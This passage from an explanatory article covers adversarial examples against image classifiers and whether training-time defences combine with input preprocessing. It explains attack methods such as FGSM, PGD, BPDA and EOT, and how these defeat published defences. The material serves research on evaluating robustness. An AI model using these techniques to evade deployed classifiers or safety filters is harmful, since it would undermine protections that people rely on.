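# Training-time defences against adversarial examples and how they combine with input preprocessing

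## How classifiers are fooled, and where defences act

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "ship". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which an attacker can fool by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. The network then returns a wrong label, often with high confidence. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues later counted more than 3,000 papers on attacks and defences since their earlier survey, which stopped at the start of 2018 (*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, 2021).

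Some defences change how the network learns, so that its internal representations of different classes lie further apart. Others clean or randomise the image before the network receives it. Because these defences act at different points, combining them may improve robustness, depending on what an attacker can do against the pair.

### From pixels to a label

The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 reserved for testing. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, green and blue value for every pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1.

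The network passes this list of numbers, $x$, through a stack of layers. Just before the end it has boiled the picture down to a shorter vector, the features $\phi(x)$. The final layer holds a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each class $k$, and computes a score for that class, the logit:

$$z_k = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$$

The class with the largest logit is the network's answer. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

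$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training needs a number for how wrong the network is on a picture whose true class is $y$. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss:

$$L(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

A classifier with three classes might give a picture of a cat logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for ship. Softmax then gives the cat a probability of 0.87, and the loss is 0.14. If a change to the picture moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 0, the prediction becomes "dog", the cat's probability falls to 0.37 and the loss rises to about 1.

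During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the network's weights (how the loss would respond to a small change in each one) and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Cross-entropy falls as the correct class's logit rises relative to the others, but it does not directly constrain how tightly the features of one class cluster or how far they lie from those of another class. Class-separation losses add these constraints.

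### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could repaint the whole picture would prove nothing, so the definition of an adversarial example includes a limit. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, start from a picture $x$ that the network classifies correctly as $y$. A second picture $x'$ is adversarial if

$$\arg\max_k z_k(x') \neq y, \qquad d(x,x') \le \epsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^{3072}$$

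The last condition only requires $x'$ to be a valid image. The distance $d$ is usually the L∞ or L2 norm of $x' - x$. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |x'_i - x_i|$. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$.

A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and ε. On CIFAR-10 the usual L∞ budget is 8/255, which papers also write as 0.031 or 8. One 255th is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, so an attacker may change all 3,072 colour values in an image by up to 8 levels each. A red value of 120, for example, could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Changing every value by 8 levels would give an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5, but the L2 budget would let an attacker change a single colour value by 127 levels.

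Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such small changes matter in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a score is a weighted sum $w^\top x$ over $n$ input values, and the weights have average magnitude $m$. An attacker who moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\epsilon m n$. Each value moves by only ε, but the total change grows with the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε of 0.031, the score shifts by nearly 1. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

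For a linear model the argument is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues held that deep networks behave linearly enough for it to apply to them too, but the evidence partly contradicts this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traces the regions within which a network is linear and reports that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different regions, with more bends in the network's output along the adversarial direction than along a random one.

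### Finding the change

The attacks that matter most here reuse the machinery of training. The attacker holds the weights fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and moves the pixels so that the loss goes up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this once:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

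Every colour value moves by the full budget, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. One step is cheap but crude, since the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss a distance ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

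The projection Π clips each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. Attackers usually start from a random point within ε of the original, and often repeat the attack from several such points.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested one defended CIFAR-10 network against several attacks at ε = 8/255, and their results show how much the choice of attack matters.

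| Attack | Network on which the attacker computed it | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The defended network | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The defended network | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The defended network | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

Every row tests the same network. Its robust accuracy is 86% or 46% depending on the attack, and only the lowest figure is useful for judging its security, because a real attacker can choose the method.

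The rows also differ in what the attacker knows. Researchers specify this in a threat model, which sets out the conditions under which a defence is supposed to hold. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model and can compute its gradients. If the defence is random, the attacker knows the distribution of the random choices but not their outcomes in advance. A transfer attack does not require access to the target's internals. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and relies on many of them fooling the target too. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends images to the target and observes its outputs. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish attacks that see confidence scores from those that see only the final label. White-box access is the standard for judging defences because a defence that relies on secrecy may fail once the attacker learns the secret,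 and because a white-box attacker can do anything a weaker attacker can.

### Three places to intervene

A defender can change the training loss. Class-separation losses, for example, add a term to cross-entropy that is smaller when an image's features are close to those of its own class, far from those of other classes, or both. This separation is meant to keep a small change in the pixels from moving the image's features over to another class.

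The training data offer another opening. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on an even mixture of ordinary pictures and FGSM examples, generating the latter afresh as the network changed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This is adversarial training, and Mądry and colleagues gave it the form in which most people now use it, a minimisation with a maximisation inside:

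$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights. The inner problem is an attack on the current network, and the outer problem is ordinary training on the examples that attack produces. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD, using seven steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around a single image and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values, which suggests that other attacks using gradients will rarely do much better than PGD.

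How robust the network becomes depends on the quality of the inner attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained against FGSM at large budgets, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD. The network must also be large enough, since very small ones trained against PGD assigned every picture to one class. Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training, because a seven-step attack adds seven gradient computations to each weight update. It also produces networks that are less accurate on clean images, by 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points when *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary ones of matching architecture.

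Finally, a defender can alter the picture instead of the network. If $h$ is the classifier and $g$ the preprocessor, the system answers $h(g(x))$. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried five choices of $g$ on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. The three simple ones were cropping and rescaling, cutting each colour value to 3 bits, and JPEG compression. Total variance minimisation discards random pixels and reconstructs the smoothest picture consistent with the rest. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs. Against attackers who did not know about the preprocessing, averaging over 30 random crops kept 40 to 60% of answers correct, compared with at most 76% on clean pictures. Learned purifiers use a generative model as $g$.

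### Why the stages looked independent

Training-time defences change how the network responds to a perturbation, while preprocessing alters the perturbation before it reaches the network. If a filter halves every perturbation, and training has doubled the size needed to flip the answer, the attacker should need a perturbation four times as large. Guo and colleagues planned to combine adversarial training with their input transformations because they saw the strengths of the two as complementary in a more practical way. An adversarially trained network is differentiable and therefore open to gradient attacks, while their best transformations were random and hard to differentiate.

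Smith (2019), in *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, sorted defences into two categories by mechanism. Defences in the first make features compact within a class and well separated between classes. Those in the second remove "non-robust" image features, which help a machine classify but which people do not see, or make them useless for telling classes apart. Smith argued that because the categories work differently, methods from each should combine well, and an ensemble whose members have "orthogonal strengths" should beat any single member. He et al. had earlier found that ensembles of weak defences stay weak, but Smith thought this did not contradict the argument because they had combined only defences of one kind.

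Smith offered this as a conjecture and ran no experiments. Smith puts adversarial training and preprocessing in the same category, defences that deal with non-robust features, even though they act at different stages. On this reasoning, a class-separation loss should help either of them, but there is much less reason to expect them to help each other.

The arithmetic of the doubled margin and the halved perturbation is more deeply flawed because it treats the perturbation as fixed. A white-box attacker knows the filter and will choose a perturbation that the filter lets through. The gains from two defences add up only if the changes that survive one are handled well by the other, and this has to be measured. The natural quantity to measure is the interaction, which is the pair's combined gain minus the sum of the separate gains.

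### Gradient masking

Robustness is hard to measure because a defence can make an attack fail without eliminating adversarial examples. PGD searches for these examples by following the gradient. In gradient masking, the gradient is zero, wrong or noisy, so PGD fails and the evaluator records high robust accuracy even though adversarial examples remain within the budget.

It can happen by accident inside the loss. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the picture is

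$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the gradient shrinks towards zero. Multiplying all the logits by ten keeps the classes in the same order, so the network gives the same answer to every picture and is exactly as easy to fool. But a lead of 11 for the right class becomes a lead of 110, the other probabilities drop to around $10^{-48}$, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero, so the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence, where nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work again. Losses that push classes apart can produce large logits and so cause the same failure.

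Preprocessing masks gradients more visibly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways this happens. A step such as rounding or JPEG compression has no useful derivative ("shattered" gradients). A random transformation makes each gradient reflect a single random draw that will not recur ("stochastic" gradients). A purifier that refines the image over many rounds acts like an extremely deep network, where gradients explode or vanish. They examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference in 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partially.

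Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking. One is that single-step attacks beat iterated ones. Another is that black-box attacks beat white-box ones, although a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Masking is also likely if random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that PGD missed, or if a larger budget does not make attacks more successful. An unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to zero, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same grey square, so any failure to do so is another sign. Passing these checks does not rule out masking, but failing one is good reason to distrust a defence's reported results.

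### Attacking the whole chain

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs with full knowledge of the defence and aims at all of its parts together. If the preprocessor is smooth, the evaluator can simply treat $h(g(x))$ as one network and differentiate through it.

If the preprocessor has no useful derivative, the evaluator can substitute one. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), from the same 2018 paper, runs the real preprocessor on the way forward and a smooth stand-in on the way back. Most preprocessors return something close to what they received, $g(x) \approx x$, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

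$$\nabla_x h(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x h(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker cleans the picture, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned picture, and applies that gradient to the original. Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps. The forward pass must still use the true preprocessor. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for the preprocessor on both the forward and backward passes, the attack became far weaker or failed.

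For random defences the tool is expectation over transformation (EOT). Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, devised it for physical objects, whose appearance changes with angle and light. They 3D-printed a turtle that an ImageNet classifier took for a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. The attacker optimises the average result over the distribution $T$ of transformations, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

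$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, h(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x h(t(x))$$

In practice the attacker often draws 10 or 20 transformations at each step and averages the gradients. Athalye and colleagues used EOT for the random transformations and BPDA for those without derivatives, and reduced the strongest of Guo and colleagues' defences to 0% accuracy.

Two of the cases Athalye and colleagues examined bear directly on combining defences. The first is thermometer encoding, which replaces each colour value with a row of binary digits, so that 0.66 on a ten-level scale becomes 1111110000. Its inventors reported 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the encoding alone and 80% when they added adversarial training. Under BPDA, accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and 30% for the combination. Adversarial training without the encoding holds roughly 50% in the same comparison,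 so adding the encoding made the classifier less robust. Athalye and colleagues explain that the encoding blocked ordinary PGD and the inventors had trained against a weaker substitute, which left the network untrained against stronger attacks. The second case is PixelDefend, a purifier that shifts a picture towards images to which a generative model assigns high probability. It did not improve the robustness of an adversarially trained classifier.

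Evaluators can also check a defence with gradient-free attacks, such as transfer and query-based methods. These are usually weaker than a well-built white-box attack, but gradient masking cannot stop them. If they succeed more often than the white-box attack, the evaluator knows that the gradients were misleading.

### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Adaptive attacks take skill, and defenders have little incentive to break their own work. Croce and Hein therefore built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune:

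- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of twice the budget, checks its progress at set points, and when progress stalls it halves the step and resumes from the best picture so far.
- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the picture over the boundary into another class, again with nine targets.
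- Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters the picture at random, keeps what helps, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The loss in the second attack answers the problem of inflated logits. In its basic form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k \; - \; z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The top line is the lead of the best wrong class over the right one, so the loss turns positive once the network errs. Multiplying every logit by ten multiplies top and bottom alike and changes nothing. On the defence with the vanished gradients, APGD-CE left 79.67% accuracy and the targeted DLR attack 41.16%.

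AutoAttack runs four attacks on each picture and counts it as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell by only three points, to 44.04%. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein provide a variant of AutoAttack that averages 20 gradients per step.

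AutoAttack is still commonly used to measure robustness. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) adopts it for its fixed settings and varied attacks. But its designers meant it as a minimum test. It isn't adapted to the defence being tested, so a defence that happens to foil all four of its component attacks will pass.

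A very large network from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) is first in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for L∞ attacks at 8/255. It was adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and reaches 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. An ordinary network in the same table has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

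The runner-up, MeanSparse, is more instructive about combining defences. It modifies the winning network by adding an operation that suppresses small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack, this appears to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Under APGD with BPDA, which accounts for the added operation, accuracy is 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without it. The same addition to another leading network appeared to raise accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but accuracy was only 68.94% under APGD with BPDA.

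Few defences that work on the input appear on the RobustBench leaderboard. It restricts entries to models without randomness and without an optimisation loop at test time, because these features tend to make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. This rules out random transformations and many purifiers, so the evidence for them comes from individual papers, in which researchers choose their own attacks.

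## How to tell whether two defences add up

Judging a pair of defences takes four measurements of robust accuracy, with the same test images, budget and network architecture throughout. $R_0$ is the result with neither defence, $R_A$ with only the first, $R_B$ with only the second, and $R_{AB}$ with both. In these terms, the interaction is

$$I = (R_{AB}-R_0) - (R_A-R_0) - (R_B-R_0) = R_{AB} - R_A - R_B + R_0$$

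Suppose an undefended network has 0% robust accuracy, a new training loss raises it to 25%, and a filter raises it to 20%. If the gains simply added, the pair would reach 45%. If it reaches 35%, the interaction is −10 points. The defences overlap, but using both is still 10 points better than using the loss alone. Other results for the pair would lead to other conclusions:

| Robust accuracy with both | Interaction | Verdict |
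|---|---|---|
| 50% | +5 | Supralinear: the pair gains more than the sum |
| 45% | 0 | Additive |
| 35% | −10 | Partly redundant: less than the sum, but better than either alone |
| 25% | −20 | Fully redundant: no better than the best single defence |
| 15% | −30 | Conflicting: worse than the best single defence |

All four cells are necessary because a paper that reports only $R_A$ and $R_{AB}$ can show that the second defence helped when added to the first, but not how much of the second defence's effect the first had already provided.

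The interaction also has more sampling error than any single accuracy, because it combines the errors of all four. In the example with 35%, its standard error is about 2.4 points with 1,000 test images and 7.6 points with 100, if the four errors are independent. With 100 images, an interaction of −10 could easily be due to chance.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

An attack that is too weak for one cell inflates the robust accuracy measured for that cell, which distorts the interaction. Overestimating $R_{AB}$ by ten points raises the interaction by ten, while overestimating $R_B$ by ten points lowers it by ten. If both are overestimated by the same amount, the errors cancel and the interaction looks fine even though both accuracies are wrong.

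Under BPDA, thermometer encoding alone and its combination with adversarial training each lost 50 points of accuracy, so the interaction stayed at −20 points. But the combination went from 30 points better than adversarial training alone to 20 points worse. Each of the four accuracies therefore needs to be measured with an attack adapted to the defences in use, and the interaction means little unless all four are reported with it.

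Adapting an attack to a combined defence can take more than differentiating through every component. A 2024 defence named Ensemble Everything Everywhere feeds a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several of its layers, and merges them with a ranking rule called CrossMax. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 61.8% under AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) lowered this to 54.0% just by running PGD for 500 steps. They then replaced CrossMax with a plain average, attacked that simpler network, and tested the resulting images on the real defence, which reduced accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the random noise reduced it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss to 11.3%. CrossMax had been masking the gradient, so the attack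 on the full defence worked best when the attacker left CrossMax out of the gradient calculation.

A faulty attack can also make a defence look weaker than it is. This happened in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report, where a bug let perturbations grow far beyond the budget. They now recommend saving the adversarial images and checking them with a separate program.

A baseline near zero causes a different problem. Robust accuracy cannot go below zero, and an ordinary network is usually already at zero at 8/255. Suppose every image needs a change of 2.5 colour levels before its predicted label flips, and each defence doubles the change needed, so that either one alone raises it to 5 levels and the pair raises it to 10. At a budget of 8 levels, robust accuracy is 0% with no defence, 0% with either defence alone and 100% with both, so the interaction is +100 points. At a budget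 of 4 levels, it is 0% with no defence, 100% with either alone and 100% with both, so the interaction is −100 points.

Real images vary in how much change it takes to fool the network, which softens these jumps. But accuracy still cannot fall below zero, so it misses part of what each defence achieves alone, and this tends to make their combined effect look supralinear. The 100% ceiling has the opposite effect, since two defences that reach 60% and 50% from a baseline of zero cannot add up to 110%. It helps to measure at several perturbation budgets, including some small enough for the undefended network to classify a fair share of images correctly. Another option is to compare the sizes of the smallest perturbations that succeed, which avoids both limits.

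The choice of unit can even change the sign of the interaction. Suppose $R_0$ is 10%, $R_A$ and $R_B$ are 30% each, and $R_{AB}$ is 55%. The interaction is +5 percentage points, but it is negative when measured in the odds of a correct answer, $R/(1-R)$. Each defence alone multiplies the odds by 3.86, from 0.11 to 0.43. Two such factors would bring them to 1.65, which corresponds to 62%, more than the pair's 55%. A cell of exactly 0% makes the comparison of odds impossible, because the factor becomes infinite. Whether the pair beats the better single defence does not depend on the unit, so "conflicting" is a more reliable verdict than "supralinear".

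### Why a stack could work

A short derivation shows how a training-time defence and a preprocessor could reinforce each other. Let $c$ be the largest factor by which the preprocessor $g$ passes on a change to the picture, and $L$ the largest factor by which the feature map $\phi$ stretches a change to its input. Let $m$ be the distance the features must move before the label changes. For any perturbation $\delta$,

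$$\|\phi(g(x+\delta)) - \phi(g(x))\| \;\le\; L\,\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\| \;\le\; Lc\,\|\delta\|$$

The label cannot change while the right-hand side is smaller than $m$, so every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m}{Lc}$$

is harmless. Because the final layer is linear, $m$ is easy to calculate. It is the smallest value of $(z_y - z_k)/\|w_y - w_k\|$ over the wrong classes $k$, with the logits taken at the preprocessed picture and distances in feature space measured in the L2 norm.

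Suppose $m = 1$, $L = 100$ and $c = 1$, with colour values between 0 and 1. The harmless range is then $m/(Lc) = 0.01$. A preprocessor that halves $c$ doubles the range to 0.02, and so does a training loss that doubles $m$ while $L$ stays fixed. Using both gives $2/(100 \times 0.5) = 0.04$. The gains multiply, so the two defences together cover the usual perturbation budget of 0.031, which neither covers alone.

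In this argument, $c$ and $L$ must hold for whatever perturbation the attacker chooses, not just for a fixed one, so a small $c$ is hard to achieve. A blur that averages neighbouring pixels shrinks speckled noise but leaves a uniform brightening at full strength, so its $c$ in the L∞ norm is 1. Rounding colours to a few levels has no finite $c$, because a tiny change can move a value to the next level. Preprocessing may also remove detail that distinguishes the classes, which lowers $m$.

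The bound $m/(Lc)$ is only a minimum, and a network may resist perturbations well above it. A deep network amplifies some changes far more than others, so its worst-case $L$ can be much larger than the amplification an attacker can achieve near a particular image.

Rescaling the features can also double $m$ without making the network more robust. If every feature is multiplied by 2 and the weights of the final layer are halved, the logits do not change, so the network gives the same answer as before to every picture, adversarial or not. The distances between classes double, which raises $m$ from 1 to 2, but $L$ also rises from 100 to 200, so the harmless range is still 0.01.

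A class-separation loss that rewards raw distance can therefore improve without any gain in robustness, which requires a larger ratio $m/L$. Fixing the length of the feature vectors prevents the network from simply scaling them up, but the features can still change more steeply between classes. Preprocessing has a similar problem. Halving all the colour values gives $c = 0.5$, but it also halves the distances between pictures, so a network needs twice the $L$ to separate them as well as before.

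### Ensembles of weak defences

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences could make a strong one. They attacked three combinations with full knowledge of each defence, using up to 100 correctly classified images per test. Instead of fixing a budget, they searched for the smallest L2 distortion that would succeed, by minimising

$$\|x'-x\|_2^2 + \lambda \, J(F(x'), y)$$

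where $F$ returns the logits, $J$ penalises an output that does not serve the attacker, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two aims.

Feature squeezing, one of the combinations, makes two simplified versions of a picture. One has fewer colour levels, which should remove small changes to many pixels. The other has been through a median filter, which should remove large changes to a few pixels. The network classifies the original and both simplified versions, and if the three sets of probabilities differ too much, the system rejects the picture as adversarial. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attackers who did not know about the defence.

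He and colleagues put the median filter inside the model they attacked. Rounding colours has no useful gradient, so they ran the optimiser without it and checked at each step whether the rounded picture happened to fool the network. For the full detector, they followed gradients through the original and the filtered versions together, and kept only pictures whose disagreement score was below the rejection threshold. The attack on the full detector succeeded on every image, with these average distortions:

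| Data | No squeezing | Fewer colours only | 2 × 2 median filter only | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

The interaction formula, applied to distortions, gives +0.71 on MNIST and −0.34 on CIFAR-10, but neither number is reliable. A single squeezer only classifies pictures, while the combination can also reject them, so the attacker faces different tasks. The CIFAR-10 distortions also look inconsistent. A picture that gets past the detector must produce nearly the same output with and without colour reduction, so it should usually fool the colour-reduced network too. That network is therefore unlikely to need a distortion of 0.945 if 0.601 is enough to beat the whole system. More likely, the gradient-free search missed smaller perturbations, and the apparent conflict between the defences comes from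 a weak attack on the colour-reduced network.

The specialist ensemble had one network trained on all ten digits and a pair of specialists for each digit: one for the classes that attacks most often confuse with it, and one for the remaining classes. A picture that fools one network should lead the others to disagree. To attack the ensemble, He and colleagues minimised the summed losses of all the networks whose classes included the target. For every image they tried, they found an altered version that all of those networks placed in the target class. The average distortion was 2.50, which they report as 81% more than fooling a single network requires. That percentage matches a baseline of 1.38, the figure from the squeezing tests, where any wrong label would do, so part of the increase probably reflects the harder task of producing a specific label.

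The last combination joined three detectors that were not designed to work together. One examined the picture, another the network's inner layers, and the third the density of the features just before the final layer. The system rejected a picture if any detector flagged it. He et al. added the detectors to the classifier as an eleventh class, "adversarial", and searched for pictures that the system would put in any other wrong class. The distortion needed to fool the system rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three.

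Transfer tests between the detectors showed why the gain was so small. Of the pictures built to evade only the picture-based detector, 96% also evaded the density detector and 43% evaded the inner-layer detector. Of those built against the inner-layer detector, 92% also evaded the density detector. An attacker who had evaded either of the stronger detectors therefore needed almost no extra work to evade the density detector. The same test can show how much any two defences overlap before anyone builds a joint attack.

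He and colleagues concluded that combining weak defences is not enough to make a strong one. Their results support this but do not rule out some benefit from combining, since the distortion rose in most cases. They judged the distortion still too small because the changes were hard to see. None of the three combinations included adversarial training or a class-separation loss, so Smith's objection that they had combined defences of only one kind still applies.

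In *ATHENA* (2020), Meng, Su and colleagues tried to overturn the conclusion by using many varied classifiers. They trained 72 for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100, each on pictures altered by a different transformation, and combined their outputs by voting or averaging. Against attackers unaware of the defence, varied ensembles usually beat those using only rotations or only shifts. But the white-box test used FGSM, the single-step attack, and even then the error rate was only 10 to 20% lower than without a defence. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) tested ensembles of this type with adaptive attacks and found that they did not provide the expected robustness.

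Weak defences could combine into a strong one. Suppose two classifiers each have zero robust accuracy, but no perturbation within the budget fools both on the same picture. A system that picks one of them at random for each picture will then be right at least half the time, because the attacker cannot know which one will answer. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) develops this idea and reports greater robustness. The gain depends on perturbations not transferring between the classifiers, and testing for transfer requires strong attacks. One of the defences the paper combines is BaRT, which applies many image transformations in random order. Its designers had tested it with approximate gradients, as *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) notes, so they may have overestimated its robustness.

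### Defences at different stages

Training-time defences and preprocessing act at different points, which is much of the reason for hoping they combine well. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) tested the general rule that defences conflict if they act at the same stage and are compatible otherwise. The pairs it tested guard against different risks. For example, one pair combines adversarial training with a watermark that lets owners recognise stolen copies of a network.

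The rule was right about four of eight pairs with known outcomes, and it missed all three conflicts. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on compatible and on conflicting pairs, was 40% on these eight and 36% on 30 further pairs that Duddu and colleagues tested themselves. Guessing would score about 50%. Duddu and colleagues scored 90% and 86% on the same two sets by checking whether the later defence overrides the earlier one's changes or removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on. For instance, many watermarks are deliberately planted backdoors, which adversarial training tends to suppress.

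This improved rule cannot settle whether class separation and preprocessing add up. Duddu and colleagues count a pair as compatible if each defence still serves its own purpose, and they left out pairs that share a purpose. They also excluded input processing, arguing that earlier work had shown it was not robust. Their rule would predict that any class-separation loss is compatible with any filter, because the loss does not rely on a weakness that a filter might remove.

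Adding a defence can reduce robustness to adversarial examples. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, combined adversarial training with a watermark, which required the network to memorise random labels for 100 unrelated images. Robust accuracy fell from 82% to 65% on CIFAR-10 and from 69% to 51% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They suspect that the network represents the watermark images close to real ones, so an attacker can find wrong labels nearby. The reported accuracies are hard to believe, because a small network with 82% at a perturbation limit of 10/255 would beat the top RobustBench model, which reaches 73.71% at the easier limit of 8/255. The attack was probably weak, so the size of the drop is uncertain too.

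Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) automated tests of this kind in *Landseer* and ran about 700 combinations on CIFAR-10. One pair joined TRADES, a form of adversarial training, with MagNet, an autoencoder-based purifier (an autoencoder is a network that compresses a picture and reconstructs it). They report that the pair was more robust than either defence alone by more than five points, their threshold for a large change. That would rule out full redundancy and conflict. But they give neither the separate accuracies nor the attack, so we don't know the interaction or whether the attack took the purifier into account.

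One reason for caution is that, in their experiments, adding a tool that explains the network's predictions to a stack of five other defences also greatly increased robustness, although explaining a prediction does not change it. Similarly, Duddu and colleagues' adversarially trained network for Fashion-MNIST had 76.6% robust accuracy alone and 79.0% when paired with an explanation method that leaves the network unchanged. An interaction of two or three percentage points in experiments like these could therefore be an artefact of the training runs or the attack.

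## Center loss added to ordinary training

Center loss comes from face recognition, where a system must often compare people who are not in its training data. It cannot have an output for each of them, so it compares the features of two photographs to judge whether they show the same person. Cross-entropy prepares a network poorly for this. In *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a digit classifier with only two features so that they could plot them. Each digit had its own region of the plane, but the features within it were scattered so widely that two pictures from one class can lie further apart than two pictures from neighbouring classes.

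Wen and colleagues gave each class $k$ a center $c_k$ in feature space and penalised the squared distance between each image's features and the center of its class. For a batch of $n$ training images, the center loss is

$$L_C = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\phi(x_i) - c_{y_i}\|_2^2$$

and the network trains on the sum

$$L_{\mathrm{total}} = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda L_C$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss over the batch. The weight λ sets how strongly the centers pull, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training. The gradient of $L_C$ with respect to an image's features is $\phi(x_i) - c_{y_i}$, so the pull points straight at the center and grows with distance.

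Ideally each center would be the average of all the training images in its class. Computing that average after every change to the weights would mean running the network on the whole training set each time, so Wen and colleagues nudge the centers using only the current batch:

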